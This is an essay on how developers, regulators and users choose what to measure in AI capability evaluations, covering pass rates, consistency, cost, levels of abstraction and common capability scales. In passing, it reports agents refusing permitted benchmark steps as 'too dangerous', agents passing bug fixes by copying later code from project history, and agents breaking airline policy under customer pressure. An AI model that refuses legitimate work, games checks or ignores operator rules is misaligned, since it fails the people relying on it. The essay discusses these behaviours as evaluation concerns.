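# Choosing What to Measure in AI Capability Evaluations for Developers, Regulators and Users

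## Who uses capability evaluations and what can be recorded

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks under fixed conditions, records what happens, and calculates a result from the record, most often the percentage of tasks solved. The tasks may be exam questions, programming jobs or simulated break-ins to computer systems. A benchmark is a set of tasks that comes with answers or a scoring method. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes capability evaluations from impact evaluations, which measure the effects of a system once people are using it.

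Much of the attention in capability evaluation goes to frontier models, the most capable ones of their time. Developers cite benchmark results when they release a model. The same results then appear in procurement guidelines and public policy debates, as Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*. They doubt that fixed benchmarks are suited to these uses, because a test written to help researchers compare models may be a poor guide to how a product performs in a hospital or a law firm.

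### From task to score

The simplest test of a language model has one question, one answer and one mark, but many current tests involve agents. An agent is a model that works in a loop, using tools such as a web browser or a command line and choosing each step based on the last one. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the evaluation of an agent into four parts. The benchmark supplies the tasks and solutions. The model does the work. The scaffold is the set of prompts, tools and feedback loops around the model. The harness is the software that hosts the run, tracks the model's calls and handles the grading.

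In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe running an agent on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 professional-level security puzzles in which the agent must find a hidden piece of text, the flag. The agent had a system prompt, a command line and a Python interpreter inside an isolated environment. It could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on each attempt, with no limit on actions or clock time. At each step the model reasoned and issued a command, the environment returned output or an error, and the model read the result before continuing. An attempt passed if the agent gave the correct flag. Ten runs through the 40 puzzles produced 400 pass-or-fail marks.

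Each of those marks is based on a log, which can cover thousands of steps in a long agent run. The log can contain the prompts, the model's reasoning and commands, tool outputs, timestamps, token counts and error codes. The evaluator decides how much of it to use.

The most obvious thing to record is whether the agent succeeded. That result depends on the grader, which may be a set of software tests, a rule for matching text or another language model. A pass also doesn't show how the agent succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues mention agents that "fixed" a bug by finding the later, corrected version of the code in the project's history. Agents can also fail for reasons other than a lack of ability. Dubois and colleagues read through low-scoring runs and found agents that had declined to carry out key steps as "too dangerous".

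An evaluation can also record the number of attempts. Cybench allowed any number of submissions, so a correct flag earned the same mark on the first guess as after twenty wrong ones. The number of separate runs matters too, because a model's output varies from run to run even when nothing else changes. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that an agent that succeeds 70% of the time on a task may fail on any given try, and a single run cannot show this. The Princeton researchers recommend repeating each task and use five runs themselves.

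Cost and time can also vary between runs of the same task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tracks the money, time and calls to outside software that an agent uses on each run, because erratic costs are hard to budget for. Both cost and time are linked to success. Kirgis and colleagues cite work in which cybersecurity agents kept improving as evaluators raised the token limit by orders of magnitude. They also cite work in which small gains in efficiency produced large gains in accuracy, because a timeout had been cutting runs short.

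Human help is easy to leave out of a record, but omitting it can mislead readers. If a person restarted the agent twice and pointed it to the right file, the success is partly due to that person. The Princeton comment makes a related distinction between augmentation, where a human stays in the loop, and full automation, noting that 90% accuracy may be enough for augmentation but inadequate for full automation.

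The last item to record is broken rules, which are perhaps the hardest to detect from pass marks. In τ-Bench Airline, an agent serves a simulated airline customer under a written company policy. Kirgis and colleagues looked at tasks in this benchmark where the customer pushes for something the policy forbids. Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, solved tasks with roughly equal reliability, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times more likely to give in to the customer. Violations also differ in severity, so Rabanser and colleagues weight each one at 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high.

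For systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory, the survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability to the properties that can be recorded. No evaluator records every property, and few readers would want them all.

### The vocabulary of a result

Each item above is an *observable*, something an evaluator can record about a model's behaviour, whose possible values and meaning are stated. "Passed or failed the project's own tests" and "dollars spent on the attempt" are both observables.

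A *measure* is a rule that turns recorded observables into a value. The same records can be used to calculate many measures. For example, if a model succeeds in four of five attempts at a task, one measure could be its success rate, 80%, and another could be whether it succeeded at least once.

- Under a rule that counts tasks solved at least once in five attempts (evaluators write pass@5), the task counts as solved.
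- Under a rule that counts only tasks solved every time (pass^5), it does not.
- The plain average is 80%.
- Rabanser and colleagues have a measure of consistency, (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. Here it comes to 0.36. A task that the model solves five times out of five gets a 1, and so does a task that it fails five times out of five, because the formula rewards repeatable outcomes whether they are good or bad.

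The choice among such rules changes what the evaluation measures, a point that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* makes to evaluators outright. (The network joins government bodies from nine countries and the European Union.)

The *construct* is the concept that a measure should capture, such as skill at repairing software. Carro and colleagues warn that people who mistake the number for the construct can no longer ask whether it was a good number to use.

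A *capability* is what a model can do under stated conditions. Evaluators infer it from performance rather than observing it directly. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability already holds a theory, usually unspoken, of what being capable at the task means.

The *protocol* is the fixed procedure of an evaluation: its tasks, prompts, tools, number of attempts, budget and scoring. *Elicitation* is the work evaluators do before scoring to bring out a model's best performance, such as rewording instructions or allowing more reasoning. The International Network tells evaluators to do this work on separate tasks from those used for the final score, and lists failure to do so among the most common and consequential mistakes.

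*Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a result in a given way for a given use. Flawed tasks can weaken it. Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline. When they removed those tasks, the average pass^5 across 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The agents had not changed, so the original score reflected in large part the benchmark's errors, not the agents' skill at customer service.

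### Three audiences and their decisions

An *audience* is a group that uses evaluation results to make a decision. An evaluation's purpose is the decision or claim its result should support, and developers, regulators and users make different decisions.

Developers use evaluation results to guide training, running the same tests repeatedly, keeping the changes that raise the scores and dropping the rest. Later they use results to decide whether to release the model, in what form and with which safeguards. These two uses conflict. Manheim observes in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that a test which guided the training cannot later show that the capability is real, because the developer has in effect trained the model for the test. Developers also care about what the model costs to run, which the public seldom sees in a headline score.

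Regulators decide what to require of developers and what to restrict. They may want to know whether a model gives serious help to someone planning a cyberattack, and whether that calls for a rule. They often rely on government evaluators that have no role in making the rules. In the United States, one such evaluator is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. For questions about such threats, a model's average performance across runs may be the wrong measure. According to the NIST draft that the Princeton researchers commented on, high-stakes risk assessments "may focus on best- or worst-case behavior".

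Users decide whether to rely on a model for a task, and which model to choose. They range from a single programmer to a bank that builds a model into its customer service. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft announced in January 2026, names business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the readers of evaluation reports. Users' needs can be specific to one organisation. In August 2026 NIST released another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, whose method is to help an organisation build an assessment around its own objectives.

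These groups overlap. A company that trains a model and has its staff work with it every day is both a developer and a user. Carro and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, group developers and regulators together as the people who ask whether a system is safe to deploy, and separate them from adopters, who ask whether it can automate a task. The choice of measures depends more on the decision being made than on the type of organization making it.

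### An invented example

The following case and its numbers are invented. Three models, X, Y and Z, each attempt the same 100 software repairs five times, or 500 attempts per model. The evaluator records whether each attempt succeeded and what it cost.

| Model | Repairs solved at least once | Repairs solved all five times | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 40 | $4 |
| Y | 80 | 60 | $6 |
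| Z | 70 | 50 | $2 |

A regulator wants to know what a persistent misuser could obtain, because someone who can find and repair a flaw in a program may also be able to exploit one. The misuser can try again after every failure and needs to succeed only once, so the regulator reads the first column of results, where X ranks first. This reading assumes that the misuser can tell a working result from a broken one, which is often true in software but less often true in other fields.

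A user who needs dependable work, such as a small firm that wants to hand over repairs overnight with nobody checking, reads the second column. X solves 50 of the 100 repairs on some attempts but not others, and the firm cannot know in advance which attempts will fail. Y is inconsistent on only 20, so it ranks ahead of X for this firm.

For a developer that pays to run the model, the third column favors Z, which costs half as much per attempt as X and a third as much as Y. Failed attempts also cost money, so the developer should arguably compare the cost per success instead. The table does not contain enough information to calculate this exactly, but it does set limits. Z succeeds on between 270 and 330 of its 500 attempts, so each success costs between about $3.00 and $3.70. The range is $5 to $8 for X and about $7.90 to $9.40 for Y, so Z is still the cheapest.

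The table also omits the average success rate, which would probably be the headline figure. It could be anywhere from 50% to 80% for X and from 64% to 76% for Y, so either could have the higher average. Real evaluations are more complicated, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* reports that rankings of agents shift with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge. The example keeps these fixed so that only the measure changes.

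The three readers pick three different winners from the same 1,500 attempts, and none of them has made a mistake. Whether to combine the three columns into one figure is a further dispute. The evaluator's choices before the first attempt had already settled much of what the columns could show. If the evaluator had allowed only one attempt per repair, the first two columns could not exist. There is no column for time, human help or broken rules, so a repair the model copied from the project's history counts the same as one it worked out.

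Somebody has to choose the measures in advance, and there are at least four views on what that choice should start from: a declared purpose, a scale of capability common to all audiences, a path to harm weighed against the burden of testing for it, or results from real use.

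## The view that purpose decides what to measure

People have to say what a result is for before they can choose measures well, and once a reader names the decision, most of the choice follows. In the software-repair example, the regulator, the small firm and the developer each picked a different winner because each faced a different decision. The evaluator could not have learned which column to print by testing more.

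*Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) gave this idea an exact form well before frontier models existed. It sets out what people commit themselves to when they decide what to observe about a thing. Many of its examples are everyday ones, such as wine, chess and traffic lights, but the definitions apply to AI models almost unchanged.

### Levels of abstraction

The method starts with the *typed variable*, a name together with the set of values it may take, called its type. A typed variable, such as a variable *h* whose type is the rational numbers, becomes an *observable* when someone states which feature of the system it represents. Floridi and Sanders imagine a researcher in Oxford who uses *h* for a person's height in feet and a colleague in Rome who uses it for height in metres. They use the same typed variable for different observables, since the same person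 gets two different values.

Benchmark scores can cause the same confusion. "A percentage between 0 and 100" is only a typed variable. Model X's score in the repair example is 90% or 40% depending on the counting rule, and readers can't tell from the percentage alone which rule the evaluator used.

The choice of type matters too. Red, amber and green are enough to describe a traffic light in Rome. Oxford's lights also show red and amber together, so describing them requires a fourth value, and an engineer building the light needs wavelengths. An evaluator who records only "pass" or "fail" has also chosen a type. The agents that refused key steps in Dubois and colleagues' runs are then recorded as "fail", along with the agents that tried and got it wrong. Adding "refused" as a third value would separate the two groups.

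A *level of abstraction* is a finite, non-empty set of observables. Someone judging a wine needs to know its bouquet, colour, acidity and tannin. Someone ordering it needs the maker, vintage, supplier and price, and whoever keeps the cellar needs the serving temperature and the number of bottles left. Floridi and Sanders treat these as three levels for three purposes. The judge's list isn't wrong to omit the price, but nobody could place an order from it. In *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test*, Floridi describes abstraction in computer science as choosing what may or needs to be observable, which differs from knowing a detail and ignoring it. The difference matters in AI evaluation because nobody can go back and observe what the software never logged.

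Some combinations of values cannot occur. The types of four traffic lights at one junction allow all four to be green, but this never happens at a working junction. A wine cannot be both white and highly tannic. Floridi and Sanders express such limits as a predicate, a condition that is true or false of each combination of values. For height in feet, they suggest 0 < *h* < 9. They call the predicate the system's *behaviour* at that level, and they call a level together with its behaviour a *moderated* level.

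A level can also make a system look more random than it is. Suppose a spectator at a chess game can see which column each piece stands in but not which row. A rook that moves up its column seems to stay still, and captures seem to happen by chance. An agent that completes a repair in three of five attempts can look erratic in the same way. If the evaluator had also recorded running time, the data might show that the two failed attempts were the only ones that hit a time limit.

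Floridi and Sanders claim that the method's main benefit is that stating the level at the outset settles which questions people can sensibly ask and which they can answer in principle. It also guards against switching levels halfway through an argument. In their example, an observer who records only how a learning program interacts with its surroundings will call it adaptive, while one who reads the code will say it simply follows rules. The two observers will seem to disagree until each states a level.

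### The repair example as three levels

For each of the three models, let *r* be one of the 100 repairs and *a* be one of the 500 attempts. An observable can be a function, so a single observable can cover every repair. The cellar-keeper's observable, for example, might give a wine's perceived quality for each year.

| Audience | Observable | Possible values | A question the audience can answer | A question it cannot answer |
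|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | *some*(*r*): at least one of the five attempts at repair *r* succeeded | yes, no | Which repairs could a persistent misuser obtain? | How many tries would they usually take? |
| Firm | *every*(*r*): all five attempts at repair *r* succeeded | yes, no | Which repairs has the model never failed? | Are the others out of reach, or only unreliable? |
| Developer | *cost*(*a*): money spent on attempt *a* | dollars, zero or more | What does an attempt cost? | What does a working repair cost? |

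The gaps in the last column are large. Model X solves 90 repairs at least once, which could mean 90 successes in 500 attempts (18%) or 450 (90%). A misuser would face very different amounts of work in the two cases, and the regulator cannot tell them apart from this figure alone.

The firm sees that Y solved 60 repairs on every attempt, but not how often it solved the other 40, which could be anywhere from never to four times in five. This hardly matters while nobody checks the work. If the firm hires someone to review repairs each morning, a model that usually succeeds becomes useful, and the firm needs a different measure. The firm should also be somewhat cautious about the 60, because a repair that Y solves 87% of the time would still pass all five attempts about half the time. If it plans to run the same kind of repair for a year, it would want more than five attempts.

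The developer's level does not include success, so a model that immediately gave up on every repair would look like better value than Z.

A moderated level does more work once several observables stand side by side. A repair solved every time was also solved at least once, so "no" for *some*(*r*) can never occur with "yes" for *every*(*r*). The rule extends to totals. Write *S* for the number of repairs solved at least once, *A* for the number solved all five times and *T* for all successful attempts. Each of the *A* repairs contributes exactly five successes. Each of the other *S* − *A* contributes between one and four. Therefore

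*S* + 4*A* ≤ *T* ≤ 4*S* + *A*.

For X, with *S* = 90 and *A* = 40, this gives between 250 and 400 successes, which is why its average must be between 50% and 80%. If a report gave X's two totals alongside an average of 85%, a reader could spot the error without rerunning any attempts.

In *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, Quigley and Maynard (2026) apply levels of abstraction to audits of whether an AI system's symbols are about anything, as the word "cat" is about cats. They separate the system's observables from those of the auditor, who supplies the standard, the test items and the tolerances. Because the description of the system doesn't include the auditor's standard, two auditors with different standards can reach different results about the same system. The regulator and the firm likewise interpret the same attempts by different rules.

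The comparison holds only while the attempts are fixed, but a change of purpose will often change the run itself. An evaluator interested in persistent misuse would allow more than five attempts and probably a larger budget, so both the records and their interpretation would differ.

### Fit with the user and the circumstances

A level of abstraction covers what someone observes, but not who will use the observations or how. In *Model Evaluation*, the philosopher of science Wendy Parker (2020) takes both into account. Parker argues that scientific models, such as those used in climate science, should be judged by whether they are adequate for a purpose. An adequate model must jointly suit its target, user, methodology and circumstances of use, so resemblance to the target is only part of what makes it adequate.

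In AI evaluation, the test takes the place of Parker's model. The firm's target is Y's behaviour on repairs. The user is a manager, the methodology is to give Y the kinds of repair it solved five times out of five, and the circumstances are a night shift with no reviewer. The figure of 60 may serve the firm well under those conditions but badly if one of them changes. A manager will make the wrong plan if they read it as "60% of attempts succeed", or if their code is in a language that none of the 100 repairs used, even though nothing is wrong with the recorded data in either case.

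Joint fit can also work in a test's favour. A small, noisy test would be a poor basis for a purchase, but it may suit a developer who runs it every night and acts only on large changes. Parker's account therefore gives no general ranking of tests, but it does make adequacy a matter of fact. Whether the manager's plan succeeds depends on the test and the conditions, regardless of the purpose the evaluator stated.

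### Purpose first in official guidance

Official guidance has adopted much of this order. NIST's draft AI 800-2, released on 30 January 2026, sets out voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models and agent systems. It starts with defining an evaluation's objectives and selecting benchmarks, then covers running the tests and reporting the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently evaluate AI systems, and acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early October 2026.

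*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a July best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft and sets out a fuller sequence. Evaluators should first state their purpose, before they develop or run anything, and repeat it in the report. The purpose might be to compare several models, or to assess the risk that someone will misuse one for cyberattacks. Next, they should define the construct precisely enough to test and say what it leaves out. If the construct has several components, they should measure each one separately or make sure that the components do not distort the result.

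Evaluators look for a benchmark only after that. The International Network advises them to survey public benchmarks, write down what each is said to measure, and inspect the test items by hand where possible. They should also record whether the benchmark measures the construct directly, is conceptually related to it, or predicts an outcome that matters. They then check whether the difficulty is right and whether the model might have seen the questions in training. For frontier models, they also need to check for saturation, the point at which the best models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them.

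The invented repair benchmark shows why the relation to the construct is worth writing down. For the firm, the 100 repairs measure the construct directly if the code being repaired resembles the firm's own. The regulator uses the same 1,500 attempts, but its construct is skill at exploiting flaws, which is related to software repair only in concept. The regulator therefore needs a further argument, from threat models or security experts, that a model good at one is good at the other.

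Purpose also affects smaller choices. The International Network asks evaluators to use the evaluation's objective to justify their decision to leave the model's safeguards on or turn them off. Its business example is software that screens job applicants. An employer worried about missing strong candidates should favour recall, the share of strong candidates that the software finds. An employer with too many weak applications to read should favour precision, the share of selected candidates who are strong.

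In practice, the choice of method can come first and shape what is measured. The International Network warns that a decision to automate grading creates pressure to choose constructs that a machine can score easily. An evaluator who wants to find out whether a model writes maintainable code may end up counting passed tests because they are easy to count. The document is also for evaluators who use existing tests, and the available benchmarks will limit which purposes they can serve. It gives a regulator concerned about cyberattacks by agents a sound order of work but rather little help with the hard parts, because it leaves agent evaluations, studies of how much a model helps a human, and the interpretation of results to other guidance.

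The agreement between the two documents is also weaker support for the view than it may seem, because the two bodies did not reach the same order independently. According to NIST (2026), the Network's preliminary consensus came out of discussions that NIST's AI center hosted in San Diego in December 2025, and it reflects many of that center's efforts, including the draft. Neither body offers a test of whether evaluators who follow that order make better decisions.

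### Four purposes and their conflicts

Researchers at Meta have tried to get evaluators to record the purpose of their evaluations. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) offers 27 questions for documenting any evaluation, based on a review of hundreds of existing evaluations, and distinguishes four purposes.

An evaluation for *development* guides training. The engineers who use it want fast results and detailed information about errors, and care less about the absolute score. An evaluation for *selection* helps someone choose between models for a particular application, so it needs to show clear differences between them and use tasks like those in the real work. An evaluation for *deployment* tests whether a system is ready for release. Operators and regulators want it to cover many kinds of failure, especially rare ones with serious consequences. In an evaluation for *research*,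 scientists want a result that others can reproduce and that measures the intended concept, even if it has no immediate use.

One evaluation may serve several of these purposes, but Bordes and colleagues note that the design priorities often conflict. Evaluations need speed and diagnostic detail for development, standardisation for selection, caution for deployment and a basis in theory for research.

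In the repair example, the developer of X can see this conflict in the cost of testing. A full run of 500 attempts at $4 each costs $2,000, which may be reasonable before a release but is a lot to pay every time an engineer changes the training data. Trying twenty repairs once each would cost $80 and give results sooner, but it would not show whether X is consistent and would be very unlikely to reveal a rare failure. The quick test therefore suits the engineers but is of little use to the firm or the regulator.

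The full run also leaves out information the engineers need to improve X, such as whether an attempt failed because the agent opened the wrong file, misread an error message or ran out of tokens. Their level would have an observable with values like these for every attempt, and most users would never look at it. The engineers would also want to add a value whenever they found a new kind of failure, whereas a buyer comparing this year's models with last year's needs observables that stay the same.

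The engineers' level also differs from the developer's level in the table, which recorded only cost. One company can need both, because keeping running costs down and improving the model are different purposes.

### One model, two scores

On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation gave OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, two scores on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's benchmark of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness.

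The Standard harness is neutral between providers, and the foundation treats its result as the like-for-like figure. The Provider Adapter harness uses context-management features that OpenAI designed. These features determine what information stays available to the model during a long run, when the full history may be too long to keep.

For comparing Astra with other companies' models when all of them run in the same software, the relevant score is 62.7%, while for finding out what Astra can do with software built for it, the relevant score is 99.9%. The International Network makes the same distinction in general terms. It says evaluators should always grade outputs in the same way, but how strictly they standardise the conditions under which a model produces those outputs depends on their goal. A prompt that works badly with a given model reveals little about what the model could do with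 a better prompt.

The higher score is more informative for a regulator asking what AI systems can achieve. A procurement officer comparing suppliers should start with the lower one. A firm that has already decided to buy Astra needs to check whether the product includes those context-management features, because the 99.9% score applies only to a system that has them.

OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". That is a fair description of its 99.9% score on the Provider Adapter harness, but a wrong one of its 62.7% on the Standard harness. The two scores also don't justify comparing Astra's 99.9% with a rival's result on the Standard harness, since the rival might also gain from software made for it. The Next Web (2026) titled its report *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which is slightly too simple because the 62.7% came from a harness as well. No score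 measures the model alone, which is perhaps the best practical argument for asking what the measurement is for before asking which number is the real one.

### Whether any choice will do

The view may seem to rule nothing out if every set of measures suits some purpose. After seeing the repair results, the makers of X, Y and Z could each announce a purpose for which their own model ranks first and cite an accurate figure to support the ranking.

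Floridi addresses the general form of this worry in *The Method of Levels of Abstraction*. He rejects the idea that "anything goes" as long as people state their level of abstraction. He argues that people can still compare and rank levels by how well they cohere with one another, how fully they use the same data, and how far they meet the demands for explanation and prediction placed on them.

These grounds have some force in the repair example. The average of 85% for X failed on coherence because it contradicted the other two totals. A regulator who looked only at the first attempt at each repair would make poor use of the data, since the 400 attempts discarded out of 500 bear directly on what a persistent misuser could obtain. The firm can check prediction by giving Y the same 60 repairs again. If 15 of them fail, the firm chose a poor guide to unattended work, however clearly it stated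 its purpose. Parker's account supports the same reply, since on that account a declaration cannot make a test adequate.

This view does not stop a company from choosing the purpose to fit the result. The International Network addresses that problem mostly through timing. It says evaluators should fix what they are evaluating for in advance, and its glossary describes preregistration, in which they document and approve their experiments before they start work with the model. If the maker of X had registered unattended repair as its purpose, it would have had to publish 40 out of 100, the lowest of the three figures. But preregistration is much weaker against a developer that has already run the tests privately and knows where its model does well. An outside evaluator, or a buyer who sets the purpose, is better protection.

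Quigley and Maynard acknowledge a similar limit in their own audits. Stating a standard openly does not show that it is the right one, but it lets other people see how far the result depends on it and try a different one. Labelling the 90% figure "solved at least once in five attempts" would help a little here, because readers would then know to ask for the other column. Under this view, a self-serving choice is therefore easier to expose than to rule out. The view also leaves open what evidence of validity a measure needs once the purpose is settled.

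### Uses that nobody can list in advance

People who taste wine or build traffic lights know how they will use their observations, but the developer of a general-purpose model does not. Customers may use the model to draft contracts, tutor children, repair software or do something nobody has thought of yet, and the developer has to decide whether to release it before most of this happens. If the purpose must come first, it is hard to see how the developer could begin an evaluation.

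One answer is to list decisions instead of uses. Decisions are far fewer, and the same ones recur, such as whether to release a model, whether to require a safeguard, or which of three suppliers to buy from. Listing them helps a regulator with a specific worry, such as cyberattacks, but helps less with a general decision to release, because whether a release is wise depends on what people will do with the model.

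Another view is that the people using an AI system should choose what to measure, because they know what they use it for. In an outline for a testing standard, NIST describes testing as driven by objectives that are typically organisational or socio-technical. Its TEVV-Athlon draft, on which comments closed on 6 October 2026, turns this into a method (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). Each assessment combines "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on the concepts the organisation wants to measure. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, lists the method's four stages: articulate and organize; define and construct; apply and measure; and synthesize and interrogate. The organisation works out what to measure only after it has stated its objectives.

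A hospital with its own technical staff could probably do this well. The small firm in the repair example might struggle, since it wanted to hand over repairs because it was short of people. NIST notes that some characteristics can be tested in theory but are infeasible to test in practice. An assessment built around a hospital's needs also cannot inform a release that happened months earlier, and if many organisations each use a different assessment, they will have trouble learning from one another.

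Floridi does not know whether people can always approximate a complex system more accurately at finer and finer levels, and he mentions the mind and society as possible exceptions. A model that people keep putting to new uses may be another, because evaluators could keep adding observables for each use without reaching a set that covers the next one.

Defenders of the view can count comparing models for uses not yet known as a purpose, but that purpose is too broad to decide what to measure. It gives no reason to count repairs solved once rather than repairs solved every time, or to choose either measure over cost. The International Network allows something similarly broad when it lets evaluators measure an abstract concept instead of predicting a real-world outcome. Evaluators with such a broad purpose need another principle to choose a measure. One candidate is to use a scale that means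 the same thing to every reader, such as the time horizon of the research organisation METR, which rates a model by how long its tasks would take a skilled person.

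## The view that all audiences need a common scale

A developer who cannot list everything people will do with a model can still try to measure the model itself. Some researchers think evaluators should start with properties of the model that stay the same whoever reads the result, such as how difficult a task it can manage. Regulators, firms and developers would then each work out what they need from the same published values.

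Suppose that, in the repair example, attempts didn't affect one another and an evaluator knew the probability *p* that a model succeeds on one attempt at a given repair. The chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, and the chance of five successes is *p*⁵. With *p* = 0.8, these are 99.97% and 33%. The regulator and the firm could both calculate their figures from this one number, and either could do the same for two attempts or fifty. If the evaluator also knew how *p* falls as repairs get harder, they could estimate it for untested repairs.

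In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) argues that researchers, practitioners and regulators would all gain from shared scales. At present, a group can claim that its system is more robust than another on a measure that only that group uses, so nobody can compare the claim with others. Reliability engineers and risk analysts have powerful mathematical methods, but they can apply them only to variables whose type of scale they know. The type matters because two hours is twice as long as one, but a four-star film isn't twice as good as a two-star film. Perrier concedes that capability is harder to measure than length, because it varies with context and changes when a developer retrains the system.

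### A score needs a theory

Anyone who builds a scale of capability must first decide what being capable means. In a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Jo and Wilson describe five definitions that psychologists and educational testers have used for people.

The simplest model, classical test theory, treats an observed score as a true score plus random error, *φ* = *θ* + *ε*, where the error averages zero and is unrelated to ability. It gives every question equal weight. Nearly all AI benchmarks rely on this model, whether or not their makers say so, because they report the average share of correct answers.

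In the basic form of item response theory, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is σ(*aθ* − *b*), where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how strongly the answer to that question depends on ability. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability along an S-shaped curve. Two models with the same number of correct answers can receive different ability estimates if one missed questions with higher values of *a* than the other did.

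Cognitive diagnostic models replace the single ability with a list of skills. The sum 3 + 4 − 1, for example, requires addition and subtraction. A test-taker who has both skills may still slip, and one who lacks them may guess correctly, so the model includes a probability for each. The evaluator also has to decide whether a question requires all of its skills or any one of them. Bayesian network models add links between skills, so that evidence about one changes the estimate of another. Response-time models also use how long each answer took. For AI systems, response time mostly reflects hardware and server load, so Jo and Wilson suggest measuring reasoning tokens or computation instead.

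Jo and Wilson tried four of these theories on seven open-source models and eight short tasks. Average accuracy and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order, but the values meant different things. One Qwen model was equally accurate on tasks about word categories and spotting sarcasm, yet its estimated ability was higher on the word task, which had harder questions. Estimates of social reasoning also rose when they added a separate skill for knowledge of the world, because some wrong answers then counted against knowledge instead.

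All five theories also treat mistakes as random. This is roughly true of people, but language models make systematic mistakes when someone rephrases a question or changes its format. A benchmark usually has one phrasing per question, and the same few people write all the questions, so the effect of their style doesn't average out. Jo and Wilson recommend testing several phrasings. They also propose an Evaluation Card, on which evaluators state what a higher score should mean, what structure the tasks have, which sources of variation they held fixed and whether the conclusion holds under another theory.

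Developers could object that a benchmark needs no theory if it helps them iterate quickly. Jo and Wilson accept such benchmarks as engineering tools, but point out that people later reuse the scores as evidence of progress or safety. I find that reply convincing, though limited.

 

Jo and Wilson's argument supports only half of the case for a common scale. They hold that no theory is strictly better than the others and that scores from different theories aren't comparable. Anyone who publishes a capability value must pick a theory, but it doesn't follow that everyone should pick the same one.

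### One number from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, compresses a model's benchmark results into one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the statistical model behind it:

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the capability of the model and *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark. When they are equal, the score is 50%. The slope *α* depends on how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty, and a high value means scores climb steeply as capability rises. Epoch observes only the scores, so a computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that come closest to reproducing all of them.

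Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities in the following table. The two tests are invented. Their difficulties are 2 and 3, and both have a slope of 4.

| Model | Capability | Score on the easier test | Score on the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 93% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 74% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 28% | under 1% |

Suppose a new model takes only the harder test and scores 50%. Its capability must be 3, which puts it ahead of GPT-5, and the formula predicts that it would score 98% on the easier test. This prediction is possible because other models took both tests. Given the slopes, GPT-5's scores of 93% and 20% determine how far apart the two difficulties are. An index built by weighted averaging could not include the new model until it had taken the easier test too.

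Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The scale's zero is arbitrary, since adding the same amount to every *C* and *D* changes no predicted score, and so is its unit. They set both by giving WinoGrande, an older benchmark of commonsense puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The scale therefore can't show that one model is twice as capable as another, but it can be used to compare the distances between models. For example, o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway between GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

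A long series of comparable values helps anyone watching for sudden change. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. They also got false alarms in 38% of simulated histories with no acceleration, so a regulator should treat an alarm from this method as a reason to investigate further.

Under the formula, a model with a higher *C* gets a higher predicted score on every benchmark, so two models can never swap places. But X and Y do swap places in the repair example if we treat "solved at least once" and "solved all five times" as two benchmarks. X beats Y by 90 to 80 on the first and loses by 40 to 60 on the second. No choice of capabilities, difficulties and positive slopes can reproduce this reversal. Unless the gaps are due to luck, we need at least one more number to describe X and Y.

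Ho and colleagues found similar swaps in real data. Claude models tended to do better than their capability values predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which includes images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Burnham, who analysed almost the same data at Epoch, named the second dimension "Claudiness", meaning strength in coding and weakness in vision and mathematics.

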